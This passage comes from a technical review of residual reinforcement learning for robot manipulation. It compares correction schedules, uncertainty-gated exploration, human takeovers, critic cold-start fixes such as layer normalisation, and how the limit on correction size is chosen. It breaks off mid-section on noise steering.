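With corrections of 1.3 mm, the displacement over 200 steps is 1.8 mm at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, compared with 18 mm when every step is corrected. The smaller displacement gives the gripper a fair chance of hitting the hole. An untrained network's corrections may also consistently favor one direction. The displacement then grows in proportion to $\varepsilon n$, so applying 1% of the corrections reduces it by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

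Yuan and colleagues tested several values of $H$ on cube stacking and chair pushing. When $H$ was too small, the robot explored too aggressively and training failed completely. A large $H$ could mean the robot needed more practice to reach the same performance, but they recommend it for anyone who is not short of training data.

For other tasks, Yuan and colleagues chose very different values of $H$ even when the base policy had similar success rates. With Behavior Transformer as the base, $H$ was 8 million for inserting the peg, 4 million for pushing the chair and 100,000 for moving the ball. With Diffusion Policy as the base, 30,000 was enough for the peg. How often the base policy succeeds therefore seems to matter less than how well it handles disturbances. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the team found that a wide range of values works and did not look for the smallest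 one on each task.

A long schedule slows learning because the critic has few examples of corrections to train on. In the peg task, if the program draws at every step to decide whether to apply a correction, it has applied about 400 by step 80,000. The other 79,600 transitions contain only base actions. The critic learns a good deal from them about when the base policy succeeds, but very little about what a correction would change.

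The schedule also raises $\varepsilon$ at a rate set before training starts, whether or not the residual policy has learned anything. If the corrections are still harmful when the robot begins to use them at every step, the successes can disappear despite the schedule. Raising $\varepsilon$ only when the success rate is steady would avoid this, but would require more evaluation during training.

### Correcting only where the base policy is uncertain

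The random draw also treats all states alike. A robot reaching through empty space with a good base policy is as likely to receive a correction as one struggling to align a peg. Dodeja and colleagues replace the draw with a test of how uncertain the base policy is:

$$a = \begin{cases} b & \text{if the uncertainty is below } \tau, \\ b + c & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They tested two measures of uncertainty. One is the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the demonstrations $D$:

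$$\text{uncertainty}(s) = \min_{d \in D} \lVert d - s \rVert.$$

One measure of the base policy's uncertainty is high when the robot is far from anywhere the demonstrations went. The other requires several base policies trained for the same task. It is the variance of the actions they propose, so it is high when they disagree.

The threshold $\tau$ shrinks during training:

$$\tau(t) = U e^{-t/k}.$$

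$U$ is the starting value of the threshold $\tau$, and $k$ sets how fast the threshold falls. At the start, the robot uses corrections only in the most unfamiliar states. As $\tau$ approaches zero, it uses them everywhere. In the can task with a simple base policy, $k$ was 75,000, so the threshold fell to 37% of its starting value after 75,000 steps and to 2% after 300,000. This is also a schedule, but it introduces corrections state by state, so an episode that stays close to the demonstrations can run without corrections early in training.

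Dodeja and colleagues tested the method in simulation with sparse rewards on four tasks: lifting a block, moving a can, placing a square nut on a bolt, and completing four jobs in a kitchen. The base policies were diffusion policies and recurrent networks that output a mixture of normal distributions. The version that uses distance to the demonstrations did best on all three tasks tested with the recurrent networks. IBRL, which trains a separate policy alongside the imitation policy and executes whichever action the critic rates higher, came close on block lifting. With diffusion policies, uncertainty-guided exploration beat all the alternatives on the can and kitchen tasks, and matched direct fine-tuning with DPPO on the nut task.

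The most informative comparison is with a residual policy that had the same kind of critic but no uncertainty test. It improved the recurrent networks only on block lifting, so the test clearly matters on the harder tasks. The comparison with Policy Decorator is less clear. Policy Decorator was still improving when the new method had levelled off, which Dodeja and colleagues attribute to the new method's better-targeted exploration. They tuned both $\alpha$ and $H$ for Policy Decorator, but tried only one or two combinations for some tasks, and their version corrects one action at a time, whereas the original corrects several.

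The robot's performance still dipped at the start of training in many of these experiments. When $\tau$ fell too quickly, the robot struggled to recover from the dips, much as it did from failures with a small $H$. In the image-based can task, the version that improved a whole ensemble of policies started well and avoided the early dip, probably because an ensemble is more robust to begin with. But running several large models at every step takes a lot of computation, and distance to the demonstrations is less reliable for images, because two pictures of nearly the same scene can differ in thousands of pixels.

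The method assumes that a confident base policy is also correct. Dodeja and colleagues found that this assumption fails for two other versions of the kitchen task, whose demonstrations include undirected play, so a state may be familiar even though the demonstrator was doing nothing useful there. When uncertainty was measured by distance to the demonstrations, the residual policy did not improve on the base policy. Ensemble variance worked better, but it can be high even when none of the policies in the ensemble is wrong, for example if there are two good ways around an obstacle and the policies choose different ones.

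Even when we know exactly where the base policy goes wrong, the best place to correct it may be elsewhere. *Improving Imitation Policies for Multi-Phase Tasks through Residual Learning Allocation* (2026) gives the example of a simulated point mass that breaks the speed limit at a dock. Replacing the base policy only in the channel phase was enough to complete the episode. A residual policy that acts only in the phase where the failure appears would miss this solution.

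Dodeja and colleagues reduce this problem by shrinking the threshold during training, so that the robot eventually uses corrections in every state. When they kept the threshold constant, the residual policy stayed near the base policy's initial performance. Shrinking it to a minimum above zero also gave a lower final success rate than shrinking it to zero. Restricting corrections to uncertain states therefore helps early in training but hurts later.

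### A person at the controls

The schedules above rely on simulation. The physical robot used by Iavorskaia and colleagues takes seven actions per second, so 8 million steps would take 13 days of continuous operation. Their longest training run lasts 45 minutes, or about 19,000 steps, which is shorter than any schedule listed for Policy Decorator. With so little practice, a robot has to find useful corrections quickly, and a person can help by showing it which corrections to try.

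In Iavorskaia and colleagues' Res-HIL method, an operator watches the robot and can take over with a hand-held controller at any time. The operator is supposed to step in when the robot's motion is likely to lead to failure, damage or an unrecoverable position, and to return control once the robot is back on track. During a takeover, the operator supplies complete actions, which the program converts into target corrections for the residual policy.

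Every takeover also counts as a sign that the preceding actions were bad. The program lowers the reward of the last three actions before it, and the reward of the action $i$ steps before the last one becomes

$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - 0.05 \times 0.6^i, \qquad i = 0, 1, 2.$$

The penalties are 0.05 for the last action, 0.03 for the one before it and 0.018 for the one before that. They apply only to the first two takeovers in an episode, so they total at most about 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 2 for failure. This gives the critic some information within half a second of a mistake, but the penalties are too small to make avoiding the operator more rewarding than finishing the job.

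Iavorskaia and colleagues tested Res-HIL on five tasks with a UR5 arm. The base policy was ACT, a transformer that predicts actions in chunks, trained on 20 demonstrations. They repeated each online training run three times and evaluated the policies from 50 starting positions. The table compares the success rates of Res-HIL and two other methods. ResFiT, which trains a residual policy without human help, started from 100 demonstrations. HIL-SERL uses human takeovers but learns the complete policy instead of a correction.

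| Task | Base, 20 demonstrations | Base, 100 demonstrations | ResFiT | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL after 10 minutes | Res-HIL at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg, easy | 36% | 84% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insert a peg, hard | 28% | 60% | 0% | 94% | 64% | 96% |
| Insert a vent lid | 44% | 80% | 0% | 84% | 50% | 100% |
| Route and plug in a cable, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 66% | 88% |
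| Route and plug in a cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 92% | 100% |

The ResFiT column shows how much a residual policy's exploration can lower the success rate. Imitation alone with 100 demonstrations succeeded in 60% to 92% of attempts, while ResFiT, with the same number of demonstrations, ended at or near zero. ResFiT might have recovered with more than 45 minutes of practice, so the result does not show that residual learning without a person fails on physical robots in general.

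Human takeovers alone did not solve the problem. A simpler version of Res-HIL kept the takeovers but left out the target corrections, the penalties and the zero starting point. It reached 24% on the easy peg task, 12% on the hard one and on the lid, and 0% on the cable, which is worse than the base policy. Iavorskaia and colleagues then removed one component at a time on the easy peg task. The full method reached 100% in 8 minutes. Without the zero starting point, it took 16 minutes. Without the penalties, success was 92% after 30 minutes and the operator still had to step in regularly. Without training on the target corrections, it was only 20%. Most of the benefit thus came from training the residual policy on the target corrections, which replaces much of its random exploration with imitation.

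How much work this saves depends on the task. Recording 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for the peg, 45 for the lid and 60 for the cable, so 20 demonstrations should take about 6, 9 and 12 minutes. On the cable task with three cameras, 12 minutes of demonstrations and 10 of supervised training reached the same 92% as an hour of demonstrations. On the lid, 10 minutes of training improved the base policy only from 44% to 50%. A full 45-minute session plus demonstrations takes slightly longer than recording 100 demonstrations, but it produces a better policy and the person does not have to steer throughout. The share of time under human control was generally lower than with HIL-SERL, and on the easy peg task it fell almost to zero.

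*HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the base policy running when the operator intervenes. The operator's input replaces only the learned correction and is scaled by the same factor. If the base policy is heading slightly to the left of a socket, the operator can nudge it to the right, which is less tiring than taking over the whole movement. If it is heading for the wrong object, the limited nudge may not be enough, and the operator can end the attempt and reset the robot. The operator also decides whether each attempt succeeded, because the cameras often don't show whether a plug is fully inserted.

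The base policies were a diffusion policy and $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Each had a success rate between 50% and 80% on three tasks with electrical plugs. After 40 to 90 minutes of training with human help, the success rate exceeded 90%, significantly higher than after the same kind of training without that help. On the task of fitting a plug into several holes, the gripper hides the socket from the cameras. Even with human help in training, the residual policy succeeded in only 50% of attempts at this task without force readings, compared with 93% with them.

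### Successful exploration and safe exploration

All these methods keep the robot's early behaviour closer to that of the base policy, but the goal in most of the experiments was to preserve reward, not to make exploration safe. When Yuan and colleagues call a large $H$ a safe choice, they mean that training is unlikely to fail. Like Dodeja and colleagues, they trained only in simulation and judged the methods by success rates and the amount of practice needed. Dodeja and colleagues also tested the finished can-moving policies on a physical robot, where the corrected ones kept nearly all of their simulated performance over ten trials each. That result is encouraging for deployment, but the test did not measure the risks of exploring on the robot itself.

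Success rate is a poor measure of danger. A robot can miss a hole harmlessly, or insert the peg while pressing hard enough to scratch it. Even a small correction can matter once the robot touches something. If the arm's controller behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, an extra 2 mm of commanded movement is harmless in free space but adds 20 newtons of force against a rigid socket.

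Liu and colleagues counted how often their robot stopped automatically because it had reached a joint limit or the force on it was too high. During one hour of training on the plug-and-holes task, this happened 15 times without a human operator and twice with one. The difference is large, but it comes from a single task, and the operator could reset the robot before it triggered a stop. It is therefore good evidence for supervision but not for the residual method. The 15 stops occurred even though the base policy was frozen and the corrections were scaled down, so these measures were not enough to prevent them. It is unclear how many of the stops were due to exploration, because there is no count for the base policy alone, which may also press too hard when it cannot see the socket.

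Iavorskaia and colleagues' lid task offers some indirect evidence for staying close to demonstrated behaviour. The robot was supposed to insert the lid one edge at a time, because pushing it straight through the opening could damage the parts. HIL-SERL inserted the lid every time but broke this rule in 16% of attempts, while Res-HIL always followed it. Since both methods had human help, the base policy probably contributed to the difference. However, the comparison covers only the trained policies, and Iavorskaia and colleagues did not report on damage or excessive force during training.

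A more direct approach is to make hazards part of the task. *Residual Compliant Policy* trains the residual policy in a simulation with the same safety stops as the real robot. An episode ends as a failure if the contact force exceeds the limit. It also counts as a failure if the robot reaches the goal by an unsafe strategy, such as sliding an object it was supposed to flip. If the simulated forces are realistic enough, the residual policy can learn from its dangerous mistakes before it controls any hardware.

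## How credit reaches a small correction

When a robot takes 200 steps to insert a peg and gets its only reward at the end, learning from a success involves two credit problems. The first is working out which correction helped. A nudge at step 40 may have lined the peg up with the hole while the other 199 corrections did nothing useful, but the single reward is the same whichever one helped. The second is working out how much of the success is due to the corrections rather than the base policy. A base policy that succeeds in 15% of attempts on its own would have produced some of the successes anyway, so one success is weak evidence for whatever correction the robot tried.

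The critic has to handle both problems, and Ma and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected it. Most earlier work improved the design of the residual policy, yet Policy Decorator still needs over a million steps of practice. In an off-policy method, the residual policy learns only from the critic's gradients, so no policy design can make up for a critic that learns slowly.

### From the final reward to one correction

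The critic's target is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next corrected action. It is called a temporal-difference target because it ties the estimate at one time step to the estimate at the next. Updates therefore carry a success back through the stored episode one transition at a time. The slowly changing copy of the critic, $\bar{Q}$, adds more delay. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, it moves 1% of the way towards the current critic at each update, so it takes 69 updates to cover half the distance.

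Action chunks shorten this chain. The diffusion policy in these experiments executes four actions at a time, and the critic treats the four as one decision, so a 200-step episode has 50 links instead of 200.

The second credit problem depends on how the critic's estimate changes with the action. Write the correction as $c = \alpha v$, where $v = \tanh(u)$ is the network's output before scaling. For small corrections,

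$$Q(s, b + \alpha v) - Q(s, b) \approx \alpha\, v \cdot \nabla_a Q(s, b), \qquad \frac{\partial Q}{\partial v} = \alpha\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}.$$

The expression on the left is the credit the critic assigns to the correction. If the critic's estimate rises by 2 per unit of action, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the network outputs 0.5, the credit is $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. If the critic's estimates are all too low by 5, the credit is still right because the error cancels in the subtraction. But if the estimates are accurate on average and slope the wrong way as the action changes, the residual policy learns to push in the wrong direction.

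The factor $\alpha$ also weakens the critic's influence on the residual policy. It does not scale SAC's entropy term, which rewards randomness, so lowering $\alpha$ gives randomness more weight relative to reward.

### The critic's cold start

In residual learning, a bad critic can seriously worsen the performance of a robot that already does fairly well. Ma and colleagues call this problem the cold start. It matters less when a robot learns from scratch, because the policy also starts out bad and improves along with the critic.

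To study it, they simplified Policy Decorator. They kept SAC, the original limits on the size of corrections, and a critic that receives the sum of the two actions. They also reused the diffusion policies that Yuan and colleagues had trained. They left out the gradual introduction of corrections because it hides the harm that a bad critic does. The tasks were inserting a peg, turning a faucet and pushing a chair. They ran each experiment with eight random seeds.

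Before training, Ma and colleagues ran the base policy alone and stored up to 40,000 of its transitions in the replay buffer. With none stored, the robot never learned to insert the peg, and it learned the easier tasks slowly. Storing more transitions made learning faster. They settled on 20,000, which is at least 100 full-length episodes. Policy Decorator stores 8,000, but only as a routine setting for when learning should start.

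To find out why these transitions helped, they compared the critic's estimates with what the base policy really achieved:

$$\text{grounding error} = \big|Q(s_t, b_t) - G_t\big|, \qquad G_t = \sum_{k} \gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

Here $G_t$ is the discounted reward that the base policy collected from step $t$ onwards, in episodes set aside before training. Without stored transitions, the grounding error fell for a few thousand steps and then grew rapidly. With stored transitions, it dropped quickly and stayed low. The critic's ordinary training error might not have shown this difference, because it compares the critic with a copy of itself, and the two networks can give similar values that are both wrong. The grounding error is useful only early in training, because once the corrections start to help, the critic should no longer match the base policy's returns.

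The reward probably makes the cold start worse. In these experiments it is −1 until the robot succeeds and 0 when it does. A new network usually outputs values near zero, which under this reward means predicting immediate success. Training on the base policy's transitions replaces that prediction with realistic values in the states the robot is about to visit.

Ma and colleagues tried several ways of collecting more varied data, but none did better than using the base policy alone. They added random noise to the base actions, used an untrained residual policy, and used that residual policy on only 20% of steps. With random noise, the peg task failed completely. They then tried noise that stayed nearly constant throughout an episode, because a robot's inertia and friction smooth out noise that changes at every step, but the peg task failed again. Collecting half the data with this noise and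 half without it restored learning but gave no advantage over the base policy alone.

These results fit the distinction between the level of the critic's estimates (how well the robot is doing in each state) and their slope (which correction is better). Transitions from the base policy contain no corrections, so they provide little information about the slope. The critic learns the level from them, and can learn the effect of corrections afterwards from the robot's own attempts.

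### Why training the critic first did not help

To avoid starting with an untrained critic, Ma and colleagues trained it before the residual policy. Using the same 20,000 transitions, they froze the residual policy, updated the critic 10,000 times, and then trained both together. All three versions of this method failed to speed up learning and often slowed it down.

Two of the versions failed because of SAC's randomness term, $-\beta \log \pi_{\text{res}}(c' \mid s')$. The residual policy starts out nearly deterministic, with corrections close to zero, which makes $\log \pi_{\text{res}}$ very large. For a network with 28 outputs, seven for each of four actions, and a spread of 0.001 on each output, the logarithm is about 154. Even with $\beta$ at the paper's starting value of 0.01, the term lowers each target by about 1.5, more than the reward of −1 does. Each target also includes the estimate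 for the next decision, so over 50 decisions the reductions add up to nearly 40. The imbalance was even larger in the experiments, where the randomness term was about ten times the size of the reward and the critic's estimates fell far below the true returns.

In one of these two versions, SAC adjusted $\beta$ automatically, raising it whenever the policy was less random than a set level. A higher $\beta$ normally pushes the policy to vary its actions more, but a frozen policy cannot respond, so $\beta$ kept rising. Yuan and colleagues saw the same runaway growth when they tried to pretrain a critic. A lower starting value slowed the growth but did not prevent it. On the peg task, using four times as much data and four times as many updates did not help either.

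Ordinary training starts with the same nearly deterministic residual policy, so it should have the same problem at first. It presumably recovers because the residual policy can vary its corrections more, which quickly shrinks the logarithm. Ma and colleagues did not test this directly.

The third version left the randomness term out during pretraining. The critic's estimates then stayed close to the true returns, but learning was still no faster. Ma and colleagues blame the change of objective, because the term came back when normal training began and the critic had to learn different values. That is plausible, but they never tested it by leaving the term out for the whole of training. An older result also suggests that the randomness term is not the only problem. Silver and colleagues used DDPG, which has no such term, and pretraining their critic did not remove the early dip in success.

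### Telling the correction from the base action

Even with realistic estimates, the critic still has to detect the effect of a correction. It receives only the sum of the base action and the correction. A correction of 0.05 is hard to detect in that sum because the base action may vary from −1 to 1 across states. Ma and colleagues call this the scale mismatch. The critic can predict returns quite well from the state and the rough direction of movement, so learning what a change of 0.05 does would reduce its prediction error only slightly.

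Their remedy is layer normalisation, a common technique that rescales the activations within each layer of a network:

$$\text{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + h.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's activations, and $g$ and $h$ are learned. On the peg task, normalisation roughly doubled how steeply the critic's estimate changed with the correction. The estimated benefit of the corrections grew steadily during training with normalisation and much more slowly without it.

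Without normalisation, the robot almost never learned to insert the peg, and it did much worse at pushing the chair. A stricter technique that rescales the inputs and weights of each layer to a length of one worked about as well at moderate size limits but poorly at $\alpha = 0.05$. Normalising the residual policy as well brought no benefit. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem lies in the critic, since the residual policy receives only the state and never has to detect a small correction within a large action.

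The evidence that normalisation works is stronger than the evidence for why it works. Without normalisation, the critic failed on the peg task at every correction limit from 0.05 to 0.4, whereas a larger limit should have helped if the small size of the correction were the main obstacle. The increase in sensitivity could also be partly a result of successful learning, because a critic trained on many successes can better distinguish the actions that lead to them. RLPD, which does not use a residual policy, also normalises its critic, to stop it from overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions. That may explain some of the improvement here.

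### A small change in action, a clear change in value

To examine what the normalised critic had learned on the peg task, Ma and colleagues sampled 1,024 states at one point in training and compared the base action in each with the corrected one. The two groups of actions were almost impossible to tell apart when plotted along the direction in which the actions varied most, but the critic's estimates for them differed clearly, by 0.27 on average. At five points over a million steps of training, the difference ranged from 0.31 to 0.52, while the estimates rose from about −26 to about −16.

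The contrast arises because the plot of actions combines many situations, from reaching for the peg to pushing it in, and the base actions differ across these situations by far more than any correction. But within a single situation, a 2 mm movement can determine whether the peg hits the rim or enters the hole.

The difference of 0.27 also does not prove that the corrections were good. Training pushes the residual policy towards actions the critic rates highly, so the critic will tend to rate the corrected action above the base action even when its ratings are wrong. The evidence that the corrections were good comes from the robot's rising success rate.

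The figure is also the credit for a single decision. $Q(s,b)$ assumes that the robot omits the correction once and then resumes it. A standard identity links these single credits to the total benefit of the residual policy:

$$V_{\text{corrected}}(s_0) - V_{\text{base}}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(V_{\text{corrected}}(s_t) - Q(s_t, b_t)\big)\Big].$$

$V$ is the expected return from a state with or without corrections, $Q$ is the corrected policy's Q-function, and the average is over the states that the base policy visits. If the credit were 0.27 at each of 50 decisions, with a discount factor of 0.97 per decision, the total would be about 7. This is only a rough estimate, because the states were sampled from the replay buffer and not from the base policy's episodes, but it shows how corrections that each add little can add up to a large difference in return.

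Since the corrections mainly shifted the average return, a critic that predicts only that average should be enough. Ma and colleagues tested three critics that predict the whole distribution of returns. On two hard tasks, none learned noticeably faster than the ordinary critic, and some learned more slowly.

### Five times faster in simulation

The resulting method, DAWN, changes the stripped-down Policy Decorator in two ways. It stores 20,000 transitions from the base policy before training, and it normalises the critic. Ma and colleagues tested it with Diffusion Policy on eight tasks, two of which used camera images, and with Behavior Transformer on four robot-hand tasks.

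On the six Diffusion Policy tasks with exact positions, DAWN reached a final success rate similar to that of earlier methods, about five times faster. On the peg task, it reached 90% success about six times faster than Policy Decorator. Results varied little between random seeds. Removing either of the two changes slowed learning substantially. Doubling $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 made almost no difference on the peg, faucet and chair tasks.

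DAWN applies the correction at every step from the start of training. It still learned faster than Policy Decorator with a tuned schedule for introducing corrections, although that schedule did help when the critic lacked DAWN's improvements. The schedule therefore seems to compensate for a poor critic, at least on these tasks. It may still be useful where early mistakes can cause damage, since the experiments measured learning speed and not the harm done during training.

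All of these experiments took place in simulation, and Ma and colleagues leave physical robots and VLAs to future work. The method reduces the number of training steps, but the number is still large. DAWN reached a 100% success rate on the peg task in under a million steps. At seven actions per second, the arm's speed in the Res-HIL experiments, a million steps would take about 40 hours, not counting the time to reset the peg after each attempt. A simulator also resets itself and detects success without error. On a real robot, some successes may go unnoticed, and each missed success gives the critic a false target.

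### A method that does pretrain its critic

*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about pretraining. Its method, MIDAS, starts from the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$, fine-tuned on one demonstration of a new task. The fine-tuned model usually goes to the right objects but often fails to grasp or place them, and on some tasks it succeeds only 2% to 5% of the time. MIDAS then freezes this model and trains a small network on top of it, which greatly increases the success rate.

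Before that network starts to learn from reward, the base policy collects 10,000 chunks of ten actions each, or about 200 full-length episodes. The program updates the critic eight times per chunk and trains the small network to reproduce the base actions. The network needs this training because it outputs the complete action instead of a correction to the base action, and would make the robot move at random if untrained. An ordinary residual policy can start with corrections near zero, so the robot initially follows the base policy.

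| | DAWN | MIDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the base policy | 20,000 transitions | 10,000 chunks, plus the demonstration |
| Critic updates before learning from reward | None | About 80,000 |
| Randomness term in the target | Yes | No |
| Critics | Two, using the lower estimate | Ten, using the average |
| How the small network learns | Follows the critic's slope through $\alpha$ | Imitates actions improved by the critic |
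| Successful episodes | Sampled like any others | Fill an extra 20% of each batch |

The absence of a randomness term probably explains much of the disagreement. MIDAS trains its critic on

$$y = r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is the small network's next action. A nearly deterministic network does no harm here, because the formula contains no logarithm to blow up. The target also keeps the same form when learning from reward begins, so the critic does not have to switch objectives. Both of the explanations that Ma and colleagues give for their failures are specific to SAC and would not apply.

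The two methods also use the critic's slope differently. MIDAS samples 16 candidate actions from the small network, adds the base action, and keeps the eight that the critics rate highest. It then improves each of them 30 times with the step

$$a \leftarrow a + \eta \nabla_a Q(s, a), \qquad \eta = 0.001,$$

and trains the network to imitate the best result. The slope acts directly on the complete action, without the factor $\alpha$. A faint slope is still a problem, because the critic has to rank similar actions correctly, but the method does not shrink the signal any further.

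Even so, MIDAS does not show that pretraining the critic is useful, because Kowshik and colleagues did not test a version that stored the same data but skipped the early critic updates. The data may account for most of the benefit, as they did for Ma and colleagues. A fair test would compare learning with and without pretraining, using one base policy and one algorithm without a randomness term. Until someone runs that test, the safest reading is that pretraining is harmful with SAC and a nearly deterministic residual policy, and may or may not help otherwise.

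### When successes are rare

MIDAS also helps the critic assign credit over time by sampling successful episodes more often, which Kowshik and colleagues call success balancing. A critic can propagate the value of a success back through an episode only if it trains on that episode often enough. If the base policy succeeds 4% of the time, a random batch of 64 transitions contains only two or three from successful episodes, and fewer if those episodes end early. MIDAS therefore keeps a second buffer for successes, which starts with the demonstration. It draws 13 transitions of each batch from this buffer and the other 51 from the general one.

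MIDAS keeps the demonstration in a separate buffer and adds the robot's own successes to it. Removing this lowered performance on the only task where the removal was tested, putting two moka pots on a stove. The MIDAS paper suggests that this may also explain some results from DICE-RL, another method that trains a small network on top of a frozen policy. DICE-RL has a separate buffer for the demonstration but does not add the robot's successes. It did about as well as MIDAS on one set of simulated tasks, but much worse at placing a mug under a coffee machine and starting the machine. Its average on the coffee task was 19.3%, with a standard deviation of 33.5 over three training runs, which means two runs ended at zero and the third at about 58%. DICE-RL's results seem to depend on whether the robot learns from its early successes, which fits the explanation, but the two methods also differ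 in several other ways.

Success balancing can bias the critic. Suppose the same action in the same state succeeds half the time because of small differences in friction that are missing from the critic's inputs. The success buffer contains only the successful attempts, so the critic tends to overestimate the action's value. Keeping 80% of each batch as a random sample limits this bias but does not remove it.

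Balancing also can't help when there are no successes to store beyond the demonstration. MIDAS and every method compared with it scored zero on loading and closing a dishwasher, a task of up to 1,100 steps. Kowshik and colleagues think long tasks limit how far credit can travel. But the base policy also scored zero, so the robot may never have found a success to learn from.

### When the same state gives different base actions

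Diffusion policies can produce different actions in the same state, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the correction from that of the base action. Dodeja and colleagues adapted the critic to handle this variation. Their exploration method applies corrections where the base policy is uncertain.

The early off-policy methods trained a critic on the correction alone, $Q(s,c)$, which is enough only if the state determines the base action. With a stochastic base policy, such a critic can learn only an average over the possible base actions:

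$$Q(s, c) = \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[Q(s, b + c)\big].$$

Suppose the right movement is 0.50 and the base policy outputs either 0.30 or 0.45. Adding a correction of 0.05 gives either 0.35, which fails, or 0.50, which succeeds. A critic that receives only the correction gets the same input in both cases, so it needs many attempts to average out the variation caused by the base policy. A critic that receives the executed action can tell the two cases apart immediately.

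Dodeja and colleagues therefore train the critic on the executed action. Policy Decorator and DAWN do the same, but Dodeja and colleagues also tested how much this choice matters for different base policies.

They compared the two critics on a block-lifting task, without the uncertainty test. With a deterministic base policy, both critics worked well. With a stochastic one, learning was effective only when the critic received the executed action. The result supports their argument, but it comes from a single task, and the base policies differed in more than randomness. The stochastic policy was a recurrent network, whose output also depends on earlier observations, so the current state would not have determined its action even without randomness. Giving the critic the executed action addresses both difficulties, so the practical advice is the same.

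The residual policy in this design receives only the state, not the base policy's action, and a better critic cannot make up for that. Suppose the right movement is again 0.50, but in the same state the base policy outputs 0.40 or 0.60 with equal probability. The critic correctly rates a correction of +0.10 highest in the first case and −0.10 highest in the second, but the two signals cancel and the residual policy learns to make no correction.

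MIDAS gives its small network the base action, but on the moka pot task the network did almost as well without it. Ordinary residual policies may still need this input, because MIDAS's network outputs the complete action rather than a correction, so it can choose 0.50 whatever the base policy proposed.

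## How the size limit is chosen and what it rules out

An ordinary residual policy can reach the right action only if the base action $b$ is close enough, because the size limit $\alpha$ confines the robot to a box of actions around it:

$$A_\alpha(b) = \{\mathrm{clip}(b + c) : |c_i| \le \alpha \text{ in every dimension } i\}.$$

Suppose the right forward movement is 0.50 and the base policy outputs 0.30. A correction can make up the difference with $\alpha = 0.2$, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ the best available action is 0.40. If one unit is 20 mm, the robot moves 2 mm too little on that step, however long it trains.

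A larger box contains every action in a smaller one, so raising $\alpha$ never lowers the performance of the best possible residual policy. But it can stop the robot from finding that policy. Random corrections grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and large ones prevent the successes that the critic learns from. The robot also has more corrections to search through. With seven action dimensions, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the box $3^7$, or about 2,200, times larger. The search doesn't become harder by the same factor, because the residual policy follows the critic's slope instead of trying every correction, but that slope is unreliable early in training.

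### Tuning the limit

Yuan and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on two of their simulated tasks. Too small a value could lower the final success rate, and too large a value made learning take much more practice. Values from 0.1 to 0.5 all reached similar final success rates on chair pushing, as did values from 0.03 to 0.1 on cube stacking. Each range is fairly wide, but they overlap only at 0.1.

The units differ too, so a correction of 0.2 has different physical effects across tasks. It mainly changes how far the gripper moves in each step of the cube task, and the speed of a joint or the wheeled base in the chair task. In the robot-hand tasks, it changes a target angle, which moves a finger.

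Using one limit for every dimension gives the residual policy little direct control over the gripper. One of the four numbers in the cube task sets how far the gripper opens. If this number runs from −1 to 1, a limit of 0.03 lets the residual policy shift it by only 1.5% of its range. The residual policy can move the arm to a better place, but it cannot hold the gripper open if the base policy closes it too early. It can influence when the gripper closes only indirectly, by changing what the base policy observes.

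For a new task, Yuan and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ close to the scale of the actions in the demonstrations and then making minor adjustments. If a typical demonstrated action is 0.1, a limit of 0.1 lets the residual policy cancel a typical step or double it, even though the correction is small compared with the robot's full range of commands.

These are the limits they settled on:

| Task | Behavior Transformer | Diffusion Policy | Diffusion Policy with camera images |
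|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cube | 0.03 | – | – |
| Insert peg | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| Turn faucet | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Push chair | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Door | 0.3 | – | 0.1 |
| Pen | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Hammer | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| Relocate | 0.2 | 0.1 | – |

With exact positions, the limit is lower for Diffusion Policy than for the other base policy on five of the six tasks they share, perhaps because a better base policy needs smaller corrections. The pen task is harder to explain, since its limit quadruples when the policy receives camera images instead of exact positions.

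Yuan and colleagues choose the limit that makes learning work, and the choice has little to do with safety. The pen and the hand are the same in both versions of the task, so a correction of 0.8 is no safer when a camera supplies the observation. Because the choice depends on learning, a better learning algorithm can justify a higher limit. With the improved critic of Ma and colleagues, doubling $\alpha$ made almost no difference on three tasks.

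A limit based on safety would depend on the robot and its surroundings. If a correction may add at most 5 newtons of force against a rigid object, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre allows a correction of at most 0.5 mm. At 20 mm per unit, this gives $\alpha = 0.025$, regardless of the base policy or how well the robot learns. This calculation covers only a single correction.

### Passing an obstacle on the other side

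A limit that suits fine adjustments can rule out a different way of doing the task. Suppose a gripper has to carry a cup past a post, and its action is a single number from −1 to 1 that sets how far to the right of the post's centre it passes, in units of 100 mm. The gripper hits the post at any value from −0.4 to 0.4. The base policy outputs −0.5, so the gripper passes on the left, where a hanging cable catches the cup. Only a pass on the right succeeds, and that requires a correction of more than 0.9.

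The correction has to exceed

$$0.4 - (-0.5) = 0.9.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the gripper can pass anywhere from −0.6 to −0.4, so it never reaches the right side. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it can pass anywhere from −1 to 0. The higher limit allows wider passes on the left and adds many collisions, but the gripper still never succeeds.

With $\alpha = 1$, the gripper can reach as far as 0.5. If the robot samples corrections uniformly from their range, one in twenty takes the gripper past the post on the right. The rest earn no reward, so the critic has no gradient toward the successful corrections until the robot happens to try one.

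The example assumes that one action determines the whole route. If each action is a small movement instead, limited corrections can add up over many steps and may carry the gripper around the post.

### Choosing the noise instead of changing the action

Noise steering can switch sides without any correction. It works on the random noise $w$ that a diffusion or flow policy turns into an action. In a flow policy, the steps are:

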